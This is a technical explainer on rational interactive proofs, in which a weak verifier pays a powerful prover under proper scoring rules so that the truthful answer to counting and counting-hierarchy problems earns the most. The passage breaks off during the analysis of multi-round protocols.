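# Rational interactive proofs: provers who are paid to tell the truth

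## What changes when the prover is paid

In a rational interactive proof, a computer of modest power (the verifier) gets the answer to a hard problem from a much stronger one (the prover), and pays the prover under a rule that makes the true answer the most profitable. Pablo Azar and Silvio Micali, computer scientists at MIT, introduced the idea in 2012 as part of computational complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or communication a problem requires. *Structural Complexity of Rational Interactive Proofs* (Musatov and Potapov, 2023) connects it with cloud computing, in which a client sends a task to a server and cannot repeat the computation to check the result. Complexity theorists already had one remedy, the interactive proof of the 1980s, in which the verifier questions the prover in a way that almost certainly exposes a false claim. Azar and Micali replaced much of that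 questioning with a payment.

### One formula and seven classes of problem

The logical formula "($x_1$ or $x_2$) and ($x_2$ or $x_3$)" has three variables, each true or false, so there are eight possible assignments. Five of them satisfy the formula, or make it true: the four in which $x_2$ is true, and the one in which $x_2$ is false and the other two are true. Anyone can check eight assignments by hand, but 300 variables have about $10^{90}$ assignments, too many for any computer to go through one by one.

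Whether a shortcut exists depends on the question asked about the formula, and complexity theorists classify problems accordingly. An algorithm runs in "polynomial time" if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length. Theorists usually treat such algorithms as feasible.

| Class | Problems in it | Such a question about a formula |
|---|---|---|
| P | Yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time | Does this particular assignment satisfy it? |
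| NP | Problems where every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time | Does any assignment satisfy it? |
| #P | Counting the certificates | How many assignments satisfy it? |
| PP | Deciding whether more than half of the candidates pass the check | Do more than half of the assignments satisfy it? |
| Polynomial hierarchy (PH) | Questions with a fixed number of switches between "there is" and "for all" | Is there a setting of the first half of the variables that works for every setting of the second half? |
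| PSPACE | Problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, in however much time | The same, with a switch at every variable |
| NEXP | Like NP, with certificates and checking time that may grow exponentially | Does any assignment satisfy a formula so long that only a short program for generating it fits on the page? |

For the small formula, the #P answer is 5 and the PP answer is yes, since 5 is more than half of 8. (Some definitions of PP use "at least half" instead, which gives the same class.) Seinosuke Toda proved that a polynomial-time machine with access to such counts can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. PSPACE contains all the yes-or-no classes above it in the table, and NEXP contains PSPACE. Most theorists believe that the classes all differ, though nobody has proved even that P differs from PSPACE.

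### Proof by questioning

An NP certificate is a proof that someone can write out and send. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) likened such proofs to those that "can be written down in a book" and described a more general kind, like a proof that a lecturer explains in class while listeners interrupt with questions. In their model, the prover has unlimited computing power. The verifier works in polynomial time but can toss coins to choose questions that the prover cannot foresee.

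The textbook draft *Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) illustrates this with soft drinks. Marla claims that she can tell Coke from Pepsi. Arthur doubts it, so he has her turn her back, tosses a coin to decide which drink goes into which of two unmarked cups, and asks her to name them. They do this 50 times. If Marla can't tell the drinks apart, she has to guess, and her chance of being right every time is $2^{-50}$, less than one in a quadrillion.

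The formal definition has two parts. Suppose the claim is that an input $x$ has some property, for example, that a formula has exactly five satisfying assignments.

- Completeness: if the claim is true, some prover strategy makes the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover strategy whatever makes the verifier accept with probability above 1/3.

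The figures 2/3 and 1/3 are conventional. The verifier can push both chances of error arbitrarily close to zero by repeating the protocol and taking the majority result. Soundness matters most for what follows because it covers every strategy, including those of a malicious prover with unlimited computing power. The verifier need not trust the prover or know anything about it. As Goldwasser and colleagues remark, the verifier need only trust its own coin tosses. Without them, the prover could predict every question, write out the whole conversation beforehand and hand it over as an ordinary certificate, so the verifier could confirm nothing beyond NP.

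A verifier that can toss coins can check far more problems. In 1990 Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, and then Shamir, proved the results that led to the theorem IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that have an interactive proof with polynomially many rounds. The verifier can therefore check the answer to any problem in PSPACE, even if it could never compute the answer alone.

The checking takes one round for each variable, however, so a formula with 300 variables needs 300 rounds. To prove the count for the small formula, prover and verifier first turn the formula into a polynomial that equals 1 on satisfying assignments and 0 on the others. The verifier then asks how the count splits according to $x_1$. The honest reply is $2 + x_1$, because two satisfying assignments have $x_1 = 0$ (false) and three have $x_1 = 1$ (true), for a total of five. A prover that has claimed six must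 send something else, such as $2 + 2x_1$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to six. The verifier now replaces $x_1$ with a random number between 0 and 60 (all arithmetic is modulo the prime 61). Suppose it draws 7. The prover must then defend the value 16, when the true value is 9. Its lie would have gone unnoticed only if the verifier had drawn 0, where the two expressions agree. They repeat the procedure for $x_2$ and $x_3$, until the verifier can work out the last value itself and catches the error.

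### A dollar for an accepted proof

*Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) opens with a story about Merlin and King Arthur, the traditional names for the prover and the verifier. Merlin is tired of being poor and refuses to prove another theorem for free, so Arthur agrees to pay him a dollar for each one he proves.

For any yes-or-no problem in PSPACE, the prover first announces its answer and then gives a classical interactive proof that the answer is correct. It can prove a true "no" as well as a true "yes", because reversing the answers to a PSPACE problem yields another PSPACE problem. The verifier pays one dollar if it accepts the proof and nothing if it rejects. With the conventional acceptance probabilities, a prover that announces the truth can expect at least two-thirds of a dollar and one that announces a falsehood can expect at most one-third, so a prover that wants to maximize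 its expected payment will tell the truth.

Paying the prover for a proof adds little. The verifier still does all the same checking, and soundness would protect it just as well from a prover that had no interest in money. Payment doesn't bring more problems within reach either. Azar and Micali show that with one prover and polynomially many rounds, the class of problems that have a rational proof is still exactly PSPACE. Payment can shorten the conversation, but only if the verifier pays for answers instead of proofs.

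### Paying for the answer itself

In the general model there is a function $f$, and the verifier wants to know $f(x)$ for some input $x$. The two parties exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds. Then the verifier computes the payment by a rule that both have known from the start, the reward function $R$. It may depend on the input, the messages and the verifier's coin tosses. It must run in polynomial time, and the payment must lie between 0 and a fixed budget $c$. When the prover sends a single message $y$, its proposed answer, Azar and Micali require that for every input

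$$\mathbb{E}[R(x, f(x))] > \mathbb{E}[R(x, y)] \quad \text{for every } y \neq f(x),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the verifier's coin tosses. In words, the true answer earns strictly more on average than any other answer. With several rounds the same demand applies at each step: the prover picks the message with the highest expected final payment, given the conversation so far.

$R$ is hard to design because its running time is limited. The rule "a dollar if the answer is right" is not allowed, because the verifier would have to compute $f(x)$ to apply it, and then it would not need a prover.

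Two payments are enough to make a prover tell the truth about whether a formula has a satisfying assignment. The verifier offers one dollar for an assignment that satisfies the formula and fifty cents for the word "unsatisfiable". If an assignment exists, a prover able to find it earns the most by sending it. If none exists, no message can earn the dollar, so the prover does best by answering "unsatisfiable". Either way, the verifier learns the truth from one message. When the answer is "unsatisfiable", the verifier has nothing to check and believes the prover only because a prover with a satisfying assignment would have earned twice as much by sending it. Nobody knows a general way to write a short, checkable proof that a formula is unsatisfiable, and most theorists doubt that one exists.

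(For the formula with five satisfying assignments, five different messages tie for the dollar. Azar and Micali's definition for yes-or-no problems asks for a single best message. Musatov and Potapov allow ties as long as every best message leads the verifier to the correct answer. Neither version lets a wrong answer tie with a right one.)

Azar and Micali show that reward functions without coin tosses cover exactly the optimization problems of NP, where the goal is to find the best of many solutions and a computer can easily score each one. Counting needs a random payment unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which few theorists expect. A collapse would mean that, beyond some level, adding more switches between "there is" and "for all" doesn't let us describe any more problems.

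### Trust without checking

Azar and Micali are blunt about what the verifier gives up: "Arthur does not verify that the computation of f(x) is correct." They illustrate this with the majority question. The prover sends a number $y$, supposedly the number of satisfying assignments. The verifier can easily compare $y$ with half of $2^n$, where $n$ is the number of variables, and answers "yes" if $y$ is large enough. It does not try to confirm that $y$ is the correct count, which theorists believe is beyond its power.

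So the guarantee holds only if the prover both wants the larger payment and is able to earn it. If the formula in the price-list example is satisfiable, a prover that searches for a satisfying assignment and does not find one will send "unsatisfiable" and take the fifty cents, leaving the verifier with a false belief. A prover that has found an assignment but would give up fifty cents to deceive the verifier will send the same answer. The protocol therefore lacks soundness in the classical sense, because the verifier accepts a false claim from such a prover with certainty.

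An honest prover follows the protocol as written, and completeness describes what it can achieve. An adversarial prover may follow any strategy, even one that reduces its payment, and soundness must hold against all such strategies. A rational prover acts only to maximize its expected payment. As Chen, McCauley and Singh write in *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, "he may lie, but only to increase his payment". The theory of rational proofs replaces the honest and adversarial provers with the rational prover, and replaces completeness and soundness with a single condition on the payment. The two guarantees don't need separate definitions, as *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018) points out, because a rational prover can report either "yes" or "no" and the same rule rewards both.

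The basic definition also assumes that the prover will go to any trouble for any gain, even a billionth of a cent. But the prover need not care about money. Azar and Micali note at the end of their paper that their theorems hold for any process that, given $x$, outputs the $y$ that maximizes $R$, regardless of why it does so.

### Fewer rounds and less work

With the weaker guarantee, the verifier needs much less interaction and computation. The classical proof of a count takes one round for each variable. No one expects to reduce that to a fixed number of rounds, because every problem with such a proof lies within the polynomial hierarchy, and if counting did too, the hierarchy would collapse. Azar and Micali's rational proof of a count takes one round, in which the prover sends only the count, and the verifier's work grows in proportion to the length of the formula.

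The prover also has less work to do. Arora and Barak observe that in many classical proofs the prover must solve a harder problem than the one being proved. To convince a verifier that a formula is unsatisfiable, for example, it has to compute the kind of sums used to count satisfying assignments. Under the two-entry price list, it only has to search for a satisfying assignment. In the rational proof of a count, the prover does no work beyond computing the count.

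This requires a rule that pays most for the true count and that the verifier can apply without knowing the count. Azar and Micali used a proper scoring rule, which comes from the theory of forecasting. Such a rule sets the payment for a reported probability so that the expected payment is highest when the report is true.

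## Paying for one answer with a proper scoring rule

Proper scoring rules originated in weather forecasting. By 1950, meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) attributed much of the trouble to the lack of an agreed scale of goodness. A forecast such as "70 percent chance of rain" is hard to grade because it is compatible with both a wet day and a dry one.

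Paying for such a forecast is just as awkward. If the fee depends only on the reported number, a forecaster who wants money will report whichever number pays best, regardless of how likely rain is. The fee must also depend on the weather, but not every such fee works. Suppose a farmer pays $q$ dollars if it rains and $1-q$ dollars if it stays dry, where $q$ is the reported probability of rain. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70 percent can expect 58 cents for reporting that ($0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3$) and 70 cents for claiming that rain is certain, so this fee encourages exaggeration.

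A scoring rule $S$ takes a reported distribution $X$, which lists a probability for every possible outcome, and the outcome $\omega$ that then occurs, and returns a payment. If $D$ is the true distribution, the rule is strictly proper when

$$\sum_{\omega} D(\omega)\, S(D, \omega) > \sum_{\omega} D(\omega)\, S(X, \omega) \quad \text{for every } X \neq D.$$

Both sides are averages over the possible outcomes, the left for a truthful report and the right for any other. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a rule "proper" if the truth is among the best reports, and "strictly proper" if it is the only best report. A flat fee is proper but not strictly proper, because every report earns the same. A verifier needs a strictly proper rule, which Azar and Micali usually call a "proper scoring rule".

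### Two rules and a fixed budget

Two proper rules are especially popular. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome:

$$S(X, \omega) = \ln X(\omega).$$

Brier's rule is quadratic:

$$S(X, \omega) = 2X(\omega) - \sum_{\omega'} X(\omega')^2 - 1.$$

For a reported 70 percent chance of rain, Good's rule gives about −0.36 on a wet day and −1.20 on a dry one, and Brier's gives −0.18 and −0.98. Multiplying a rule by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the best report where it was, so negative scores are no obstacle in themselves. (Much of the recent statistical literature reverses the sign, so that low scores are good, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) explains. A payment needs the older convention.)

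The verifier in a rational proof must keep every payment between zero and a fixed budget, which is impossible with Good's rule because its scores have no lower bound. A forecaster who gives an event one chance in a million scores −13.8 if it happens, and one who gives it no chance scores minus infinity. Adding a fixed bonus to every score doesn't solve the problem. Even if the farmer forbids reports of zero, a small enough probability can produce a loss larger than the bonus, and the forecaster would then have to pay the farmer. Brier's scores always lie between −2 and 0, so adding 2 turns them into payments between zero and two dollars. Azar and Micali chose Brier's rule for this reason.

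### Turning a count into a forecast

The number of satisfying assignments of a formula is fixed, but Azar and Micali turn it into a probability by imagining an assignment picked at random. If five of eight assignments satisfy the formula, a random one does so with probability 5/8, and a prover that knows the count knows this probability exactly. The farmer has to wait for tomorrow's weather, but the verifier can produce the outcome by drawing an assignment and testing it.

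For a formula with $n$ variables, the protocol runs as follows.

1. The prover sends a number $y$ between 0 and $2^n$, supposedly the number of satisfying assignments. The verifier computes $q = y/2^n$.
2. The verifier tosses $n$ coins to choose an assignment and tests it. It sets $b = 1$ if the assignment satisfies the formula and $b = 0$ if not.
3. The verifier pays

$$R = \begin{cases} 2q - q^2 - (1-q)^2 + 1 & \text{if } b = 1, \\ 2(1-q) - q^2 - (1-q)^2 + 1 & \text{if } b = 0. \end{cases}$$

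These expressions are Brier's rule plus 2, for a forecast that gives probability $q$ to the outcome 1. They simplify to $2 - 2(1-q)^2$ when $b=1$ and $2 - 2q^2$ when $b=0$. The prover therefore starts with two dollars and loses twice the squared distance between its forecast $q$ and the bit $b$.

The prover must report its answer before the verifier draws the test assignment. A prover that knew the assignment in advance would also know $b$, so it would report either $2^n$ or 0 and collect the full two dollars every time.

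For the formula from earlier, with three variables and five satisfying assignments, some possible reports earn the following amounts in dollars.

| Reported count | Payment if the test assignment satisfies the formula | Payment if it does not | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 (true) | 1.71875 | 1.21875 | 1.53125 |
| 6 | 1.875 | 0.875 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 1.25 |

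A prover that claims 8 earns more than an honest one whenever the test assignment satisfies the formula, which happens in five plays out of eight. In the other three, it earns so much less that its average is lower. The protocol therefore gives the right incentive only to a prover that cares about its average earnings.

### The loss from a wrong count

Let $p$ be the true fraction of satisfying assignments. The bit $b$ is 1 with probability $p$, so a prover that reports $q$ can expect

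$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\,(4q - 2q^2) + (1-p)(2 - 2q^2) = 2 - 2p + 4pq - 2q^2.$$

Completing the square separates what the prover controls from what it does not:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 2 - 2p(1-p) - 2(p-q)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on the report. It is zero when $q = p$ and negative otherwise, so the true count is the unique best answer. Any other report has an expected loss of $2(p-q)^2$. In the example, reporting 4 instead of 5 makes $p - q$ equal to 1/8 and costs 2/64 of a dollar, or 0.03125, as in the table. A prover that is off by one on a formula with 300 variables loses only about $5 \times 10^{-181}$ dollars, but a perfectly rational prover would still avoid that loss.

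The other terms set the honest prover's income between $1.50 and $2. The prover earns the least when exactly half of the assignments satisfy the formula, because the test's outcome is then hardest to predict, and the most when all or none of them do. Its income does not depend on how hard the counting is.

*Rational Proofs* omits the factor 2 in front of $q$ and $1-q$ in one displayed equation, but includes it in the step-by-step description of the protocol. Without the factor, the expected payment peaks at $q = (1+2p)/4$, halfway between the true fraction and one half. If all eight assignments satisfied the formula, the prover would maximize its expected payment by reporting six. With five satisfying assignments, the peak is at 4.5, so reporting 4 or 5 gives the same expected payment and the verifier can no longer rely on the answer.

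The verifier uses the single test in step 2 only to decide how much to pay. The test gives almost no evidence about the count. A result of $b = 1$ rules out only a count of zero. Finding the exact count by repeated random tests would take more tests than there are assignments.

If the verifier prefers to pay all or nothing, it can replace the payment with a lottery. Musatov and Potapov show how to do this for any payment between 0 and 1. The verifier writes the amount in binary, picks the first digit with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4 and so on, and pays one dollar if the digit it picked is a 1. The chance of winning equals the original amount. In the example, the honest prover's payment of $1.71875 would become a 55-in-64 chance of two dollars. Every report has the same expected payment as before, so the same report is still the best one.

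### From one formula to all of #P

The protocol also covers every other counting problem in #P. Suppose the verifier wants to know how many routes visit each city on a map exactly once. The verifier can translate the map, in polynomial time, into a formula that has exactly as many satisfying assignments as the map has routes, and then pay the prover for the formula's count. Because the two numbers are equal, reporting the wrong number of routes costs the prover money. If the translation takes time proportional to the size of the input, so does all of the verifier's work.

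Azar and Micali point out that this proof is also "zero-knowledge", a notion from the 1985 paper by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff. In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier learns only that a claim is true. In the counting protocol, the prover sends only the answer, so the verifier can learn nothing about how the prover found it.

### Majorities from a single bit

The count answers PP's majority questions, but if the verifier wants only the majority answer, the prover can send a much shorter message. Musatov and Potapov describe a protocol in which the prover sends one bit, 1 for "more than half" and 0 for "less than half". The verifier tests a random assignment and pays one dollar if the result matches the bit. In the example, the bit 1 earns 5/8 of a dollar on average and the bit 0 earns 3/8.

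This is the farmer's faulty fee again, with the reports restricted to 0 and 1. Under that fee, a forecaster does best by reporting whichever extreme is nearer the true probability. This doesn't reveal the probability itself, but it is enough to answer a majority question. The fee fails only when exactly half of the assignments satisfy the formula, because the prover then earns the same for either bit. The verifier can avoid such ties by adding two more random bits to the test and shifting the chance of success by a tiny amount.

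Musatov and Potapov prove that one-round rational proofs of yes-or-no problems still cover exactly the class PP when the prover can send up to about $\log n$ bits, where $n$ is now the length of the input. There are only polynomially many messages that short, so a knockout tournament can find the one with the highest expected payment. Each match compares the expected payments of two messages, which is itself a majority question. Suppose we randomly draw one all-or-nothing payment for each message, give the match to the message that wins a dollar, and toss a coin if both or neither do. The message with the higher expected payment then wins the match more than half of the time. By an earlier theorem of Fortnow and Reingold, combining the results of all these matches does not lead outside PP.

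Nobody knows whether longer messages enlarge the class. One problem that might require them is deciding whether a formula has an odd or even number of satisfying assignments. The prover can answer in one round by sending the full count, which takes about as many bits as the formula has variables. Musatov and Potapov show that the prover cannot manage with far fewer bits if the verifier uses the formula only to draw random test results, as in all the protocols above. For each fixed message, the expected payment is then a polynomial in $p$ of modest degree. Each time the true count rises by one, the correct answer switches between odd and even, so the best-paid message must change. If there were only a few short messages, the payments for some two of them would have to cross exponentially many times, which is impossible for two different polynomials of modest degree.

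### The whole polynomial hierarchy in one round

Toda's theorem extends the counting protocol to the whole polynomial hierarchy. In the form that Azar and Micali use, it says that every problem in the hierarchy has a polynomial-time procedure that produces one formula and, given the number of its satisfying assignments, computes the yes-or-no answer.

The verifier can run this procedure itself until it needs the count. It then asks the prover for the count, pays by the scoring rule and finishes the calculation. The prover earns nothing from the final "yes" or "no", so it has no reason to distort the count in favor of either. The exchange takes one round, however many switches between "there is" and "for all" the original question contains. The one-bit protocol might not be enough for this, because nobody has proved that PP contains the polynomial hierarchy.

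Asking for several counts gives the prover a new reason to lie if later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose the true answer to the first question is five, and giving it leads to a second formula that half of the assignments satisfy. An honest answer about that formula earns $1.50. The false answer four leads instead to a formula that every assignment satisfies, and an honest answer about that one earns $2. A prover who answers four loses about three cents on the first question but gains 50 cents on the second.

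Musatov and Potapov remove the temptation by shrinking the later payments. If the verifier divides the second payment by 100, the prover can gain at most two cents from it, which is less than the three cents it loses by lying on the first answer. With more questions, the verifier keeps shrinking the payments so that all the remaining ones together are worth less than the smallest possible loss on the current answer. The prover can send all its answers in a single message, because the verifier can use them to work out which questions it would have asked. Any polynomial-time calculation that calls on one-round rational proofs therefore still needs only one round.

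### Why the verifier must toss coins

Without coin tosses, a payment can handle only the optimization problems of NP, because the verifier can compute what any given message would earn, and only finding the best message is hard. Someone with access to answers for NP problems could find it without the prover, by asking whether any message earns at least 50 cents, then at least 75 cents, and narrowing the range until only the highest payment remains. A few more such questions would reveal the message. If such a payment could elicit counts, this search would find them too, and by Toda's theorem it would solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, which would then collapse.

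When the verifier tosses coins, even the expected payment for a single message is hard to compute. In the counting protocol, it is an average over all $2^n$ test assignments, so computing it exactly requires knowing how many of them satisfy the formula. The verifier can't compute this average, but it only has to draw one assignment and pay what the rule prescribes for that draw. The prover can compute the average and chooses the report that maximizes it.

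Most theorists expect coin tosses to make no such difference in classical proofs in which the prover sends one message. Under a widely believed conjecture, a verifier that receives the message and then tosses coins to check it can verify only problems in NP.

### Forecasts with many outcomes

The counting protocol works with a forecast that has only two outcomes, even when the formula has $2^{300}$ assignments. Other forecasts can't be reduced to two outcomes this way. Azar and Micali (2012), in *The Query Complexity of Scoring Rules*, give the example of an election in which two parties compete for each of 50 provinces. There are $2^{50}$ possible results, about a quadrillion, and a complete forecast assigns a probability to each. An expert might still convey such a forecast compactly, for instance as a short program that computes the probability of any given result, but the verifier would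 have trouble computing the payment.

Brier's rule needs the sum of the squares of all the probabilities, so the verifier would have to look up a quadrillion numbers. Good's rule needs only the probability of the actual outcome, but its payments have no lower limit. A lemma of McCarthy and Savage shows that, with three or more outcomes, every proper rule that uses only this probability has the form $a + b \ln X(\omega)$ with $b > 0$, so all such rules have payments with no lower limit.

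Azar and Micali prove that looking up a few more probabilities does not help. A rule that uses no randomness and never pays less than zero must look up more than a quarter of all the probabilities, or some 280 trillion in the election. If it looks up a quarter or fewer, a theorem about graphs guarantees that there are three outcomes where the payment for each does not depend on the reported probabilities of the other two. For forecasts that concentrate on those three, the rule looks up only the probability of the actual outcome, so by the lemma it must be logarithmic there, and its payments can fall below any limit.

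Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry had constructed a rule without coin tosses that needs only about 100 lookups for the election, but it is proper only if every outcome has some chance, so an expert who considers some results impossible could not report this truthfully. Adding a small probability to every outcome avoids the restriction but may ruin the forecast. For example, if an expert is certain that a number between 1 and $2^n$ will be 1, and $n$ is large, even a tiny addition to each outcome moves the forecast's average to around the middle of the range.

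Randomness helps with this problem too. In Azar and Micali's solution the verifier picks one outcome $\alpha$ uniformly at random, from all $|\Omega|$ possible outcomes, and pays

$$\frac{2}{|\Omega|}X(\omega) - X(\alpha)^2 + 1.$$

This takes two lookups, and the payment is never negative. Averaged over the choice of $\alpha$, the payment equals Brier's rule divided by $|\Omega|$, plus a constant, so telling the truth still maximizes the expected payment. But the division also shrinks the expected loss from a false report to the sum of the squared errors divided by $|\Omega|$. In the election, this is less than two quadrillionths of a dollar even for the worst possible forecast.

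The verifier can avoid this shrinkage if it can draw a random outcome from the reported forecast. In another version of *Rational Proofs*, Azar and Micali state that one such draw and two lookups suffice for a bounded proper rule. One such rule pays $2X(\omega) - X(\alpha) + 1$, where $\alpha$ is drawn from $X$. The average of $X(\alpha)$ equals the sum of squares in Brier's rule, so the penalty keeps its full size.

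Azar and Micali report that the verifier can also ask for cumulative probabilities, each the chance that the outcome comes no later than a given one in some fixed order. A bounded proper rule then needs a number of lookups proportional to the logarithm of the number of outcomes, roughly 50 for the election. However, the expert and the verifier first have to agree on the order, and an expert who has a formula for the individual probabilities may need a lot of computation to add them up.

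With so many outcomes, the verifier also has to make sure that the reported probabilities sum to 1, because under Good's rule an expert who doubles every probability gains $\ln 2$ whatever happens. The counting protocol avoids this problem because the verifier computes both probabilities, $q$ and $1-q$, from the one number that the prover sends. For larger forecasts, Azar and Micali suggest that the expert separately prove that the probabilities sum to 1, possibly with another rational proof.

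## Several rounds, and the comparison with classical interactive proofs

In the counting protocol, the verifier runs the random test alone, because checking a single assignment is easy. For some questions, the test is too hard for the verifier, which must ask the prover for help. A prover paid for several answers may lie in one to earn more on another. When the verifier wanted a list of counts, it could remove this temptation by shrinking the later payments, and the prover could still send the whole list in one message. When the verifier needs help with the test, it has to toss coins between answers, so one message is no longer enough.

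### A majority of majorities

Suppose a formula has five variables, two "outer" and three "inner". Each of the four settings of the outer variables is a branch, which leaves a smaller formula with eight assignments of the inner variables. Suppose also that five of the eight satisfy the formula in each of the first three branches, and none do in the fourth. The outer question is whether more than half of the branches have a satisfying majority. The answer is yes, since three of the four do, even though only 15 of all 32 assignments, fewer than half, satisfy the formula. In the same way, a party can win most districts with a minority of the votes.

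Questions like this make up the counting hierarchy (CH), which Klaus Wagner introduced in the 1980s. Its lowest level, $\mathrm{CP}_0$, is P. The next, $\mathrm{CP}_1$, is PP, and $\mathrm{CP}_k$ contains the questions with $k$ nested majorities. Jacobo Torán showed that $\mathrm{CP}_k$ is also the class of majority questions in which the test for each branch may use one answer from the level below. CH is the union of the levels for every fixed $k$. It lies within PSPACE and contains the polynomial hierarchy, which is already in $\mathrm{CP}_2$ by Toda's theorem.

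CH also contains problems whose definitions don't involve majorities. *Hilbert's Nullstellensatz is in the Counting Hierarchy* (2026) shows that CH contains the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a common solution in the complex numbers.

### Paying for both answers

To test the prover's answer to the outer question, the verifier can pick a random branch and ask whether that branch has a satisfying majority. It can pay for this inner answer with the one-bit protocol, drawing a random inner assignment and paying a dollar if the result matches the prover's bit. Suppose it pays a second dollar if the inner answer matches the outer one.

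This arrangement fails because the prover now supplies the result of its own test. In the example, the prover does best by answering "no" to the outer question and then calling every branch a "no", so the verifier gets the wrong answer. The prover always collects the second dollar, and the inner lies cost it only 25 cents each in three branches out of four.

Musatov and Potapov give a protocol that avoids this.

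1. The prover sends a bit $b$, its answer to the outer question.
2. The verifier picks a branch at random and reveals it.
3. The two carry out a rational proof for the inner question in that branch. Let $\pi$ be the resulting answer and $R$, between 0 and 1, the payment that this proof would normally earn.
4. The verifier pays

$$\tfrac{1}{2}R + \tfrac{\Delta}{4}\,[b = \pi],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the two bits agree and 0 if they don't, and takes $b$ as the answer to the outer question.

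$\Delta$ is a lower bound on the expected loss in $R$ when the prover first departs from its best messages in the inner proof. With eight inner assignments and no ties, the probability of winning the inner dollar is at least 1/4 higher with the true bit than with the false one, so $\Delta = 1/4$. A lie in the inner proof then costs the prover at least $\Delta/2$, or 12.5 cents, and can gain it at most $\Delta/4$, or 6.25 cents. The prover therefore answers the inner question truthfully, whatever it announced before. Because it expects to answer truthfully, its best announcement is the one that most branches will match.

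| Strategy | Expected payment with two full dollars | Expected payment in Musatov and Potapov's protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Announce "yes" (true), then answer truthfully | 1.469 | 0.406 |
| Announce "no", then answer truthfully | 0.969 | 0.375 |
| Announce "no", then call every branch "no" | 1.531 | 0.328 |
| Announce "yes", then call every branch "yes" | 1.469 | 0.297 |

The verifier can find a suitable $\Delta$ without knowing the counts. If every payment has at most $t$ binary digits after the point and the verifier tosses at most $l$ coins, every expected payment is a multiple of $2^{-(t+l)}$. Two different expected payments therefore differ by at least $2^{-(t+l)}$, and the verifier can use this number as $\Delta$.

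### Why the outer answer comes first

The prover must commit to $b$ before it sees the branch, just as it had to report its count before the verifier drew a test assignment. Otherwise it would know the true inner answer and repeat that as the outer answer. In the example, it would announce "no" whenever the verifier drew the fourth branch. The verifier would then learn only about the branch it drew.

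Azar and Micali use the opposite order in the step-by-step protocol of *Rational Proofs*. Their verifier draws the branch, settles the inner question with one group of provers, and then asks a new prover for the outer count. This works if the new prover has not seen the branch. But they also remark that the verifier may reveal its coin tosses, and they later replace all the provers with a single one, which would have seen the branch while answering the inner question. The theorem holds if the verifier asks for the outer count first, as in Shankar's lecture notes (2023) in *Topics in Advanced Cryptography*. Musatov and Potapov do the same with their single bit.

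Although the outer answer comes first, it earns the smaller payment. The verifier picks the branch at random, so the outer answer doesn't affect what the prover can earn from the inner proof. But the inner answer determines whether the verifier makes the outer payment, so the prover might be tempted to lie in the inner answer. In the earlier example with a list of counts, the first answer determined which formula came next, so the verifier had to shrink the second payment. In both cases, if a lie in one answer can raise another payment, the verifier must make that other payment too small to make the lie worthwhile.

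### Any fixed number of levels

Azar and Micali extend the argument to $k$ nested majorities by induction. They begin with $k$ separate provers, each of which answers one question and cares only about its own payment. The inductive hypothesis is that $k-1$ provers can handle every problem in $\mathrm{CP}_{k-1}$. For a problem in $\mathrm{CP}_k$, the verifier asks one more prover how many branches give a "yes". It then picks a random branch, uses the other $k-1$ provers to find that branch's answer, and scores the new prover's count against the answer by Brier's rule. Because the other provers have told the truth, the answer is correct for a randomly chosen branch, and the new prover does best to report the true count.

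A single prover that gives all $k$ answers would consider the sum of the payments. Azar and Micali scale each payment to lie between 0 and 1 and then pay

$$R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}R_k, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\Delta}{1+\Delta},$$

where $R_1$ is the payment for the innermost answer and $\Delta$ is now the smallest expected loss from a single false answer. The factor $\gamma$ is just small enough. All the payments after the first add up to less than

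$$\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = \Delta,$$

so a lie in the innermost answer costs at least $\Delta$ and gains less than $\Delta$. The same calculation, multiplied by a power of $\gamma$, covers each of the other answers.

With three levels of three variables each, a prover whose count is off by one loses $(1/8)^2$, so $\Delta = 1/64$ and $\gamma = 1/65$. The weights are 1, 1/65 and 1/4225, and the last two add up to 0.01562, slightly less than 1/64. With 300 variables at each level, the second weight is already about $2 \times 10^{-181}$. Azar (2014) acknowledges in *Super-Efficient Rational Proofs* that these proofs require a prover that responds to exponentially small losses.

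Azar and Micali adapted the discount from research on prediction markets, in which traders bet on future events and may mislead each other early to profit later. In that research, the discount made traders only approximately truthful. The prover's reports, however, have a fixed number of digits, so there is a smallest possible lie. Discounting later payments to less than the prover would lose by telling that lie makes exact truth the best policy.

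Each level of nesting takes one round, in which the prover reports an answer and the verifier picks a branch at random. If $\mathrm{DRMA}[k]$ is the class of yes-or-no problems that have a rational proof with $k$ rounds, then $\mathrm{CP}_k \subseteq \mathrm{DRMA}[k]$.

### Working out what the prover will do

To show that constant-round rational proofs cannot go beyond the counting hierarchy, Azar and Micali work out how hard it is to predict a rational prover. If someone can compute the prover's best messages without the prover, they can also compute the answer to which those messages lead. With two rounds, messages $m_1$ and $m_2$ and coin tosses $r_1$ and $r_2$, the best result that the prover can expect is

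$$\max_{m_1} \mathbb{E}_{r_1} \max_{m_2} \mathbb{E}_{r_2}\, R(x, m_1, r_1, m_2, r_2).$$

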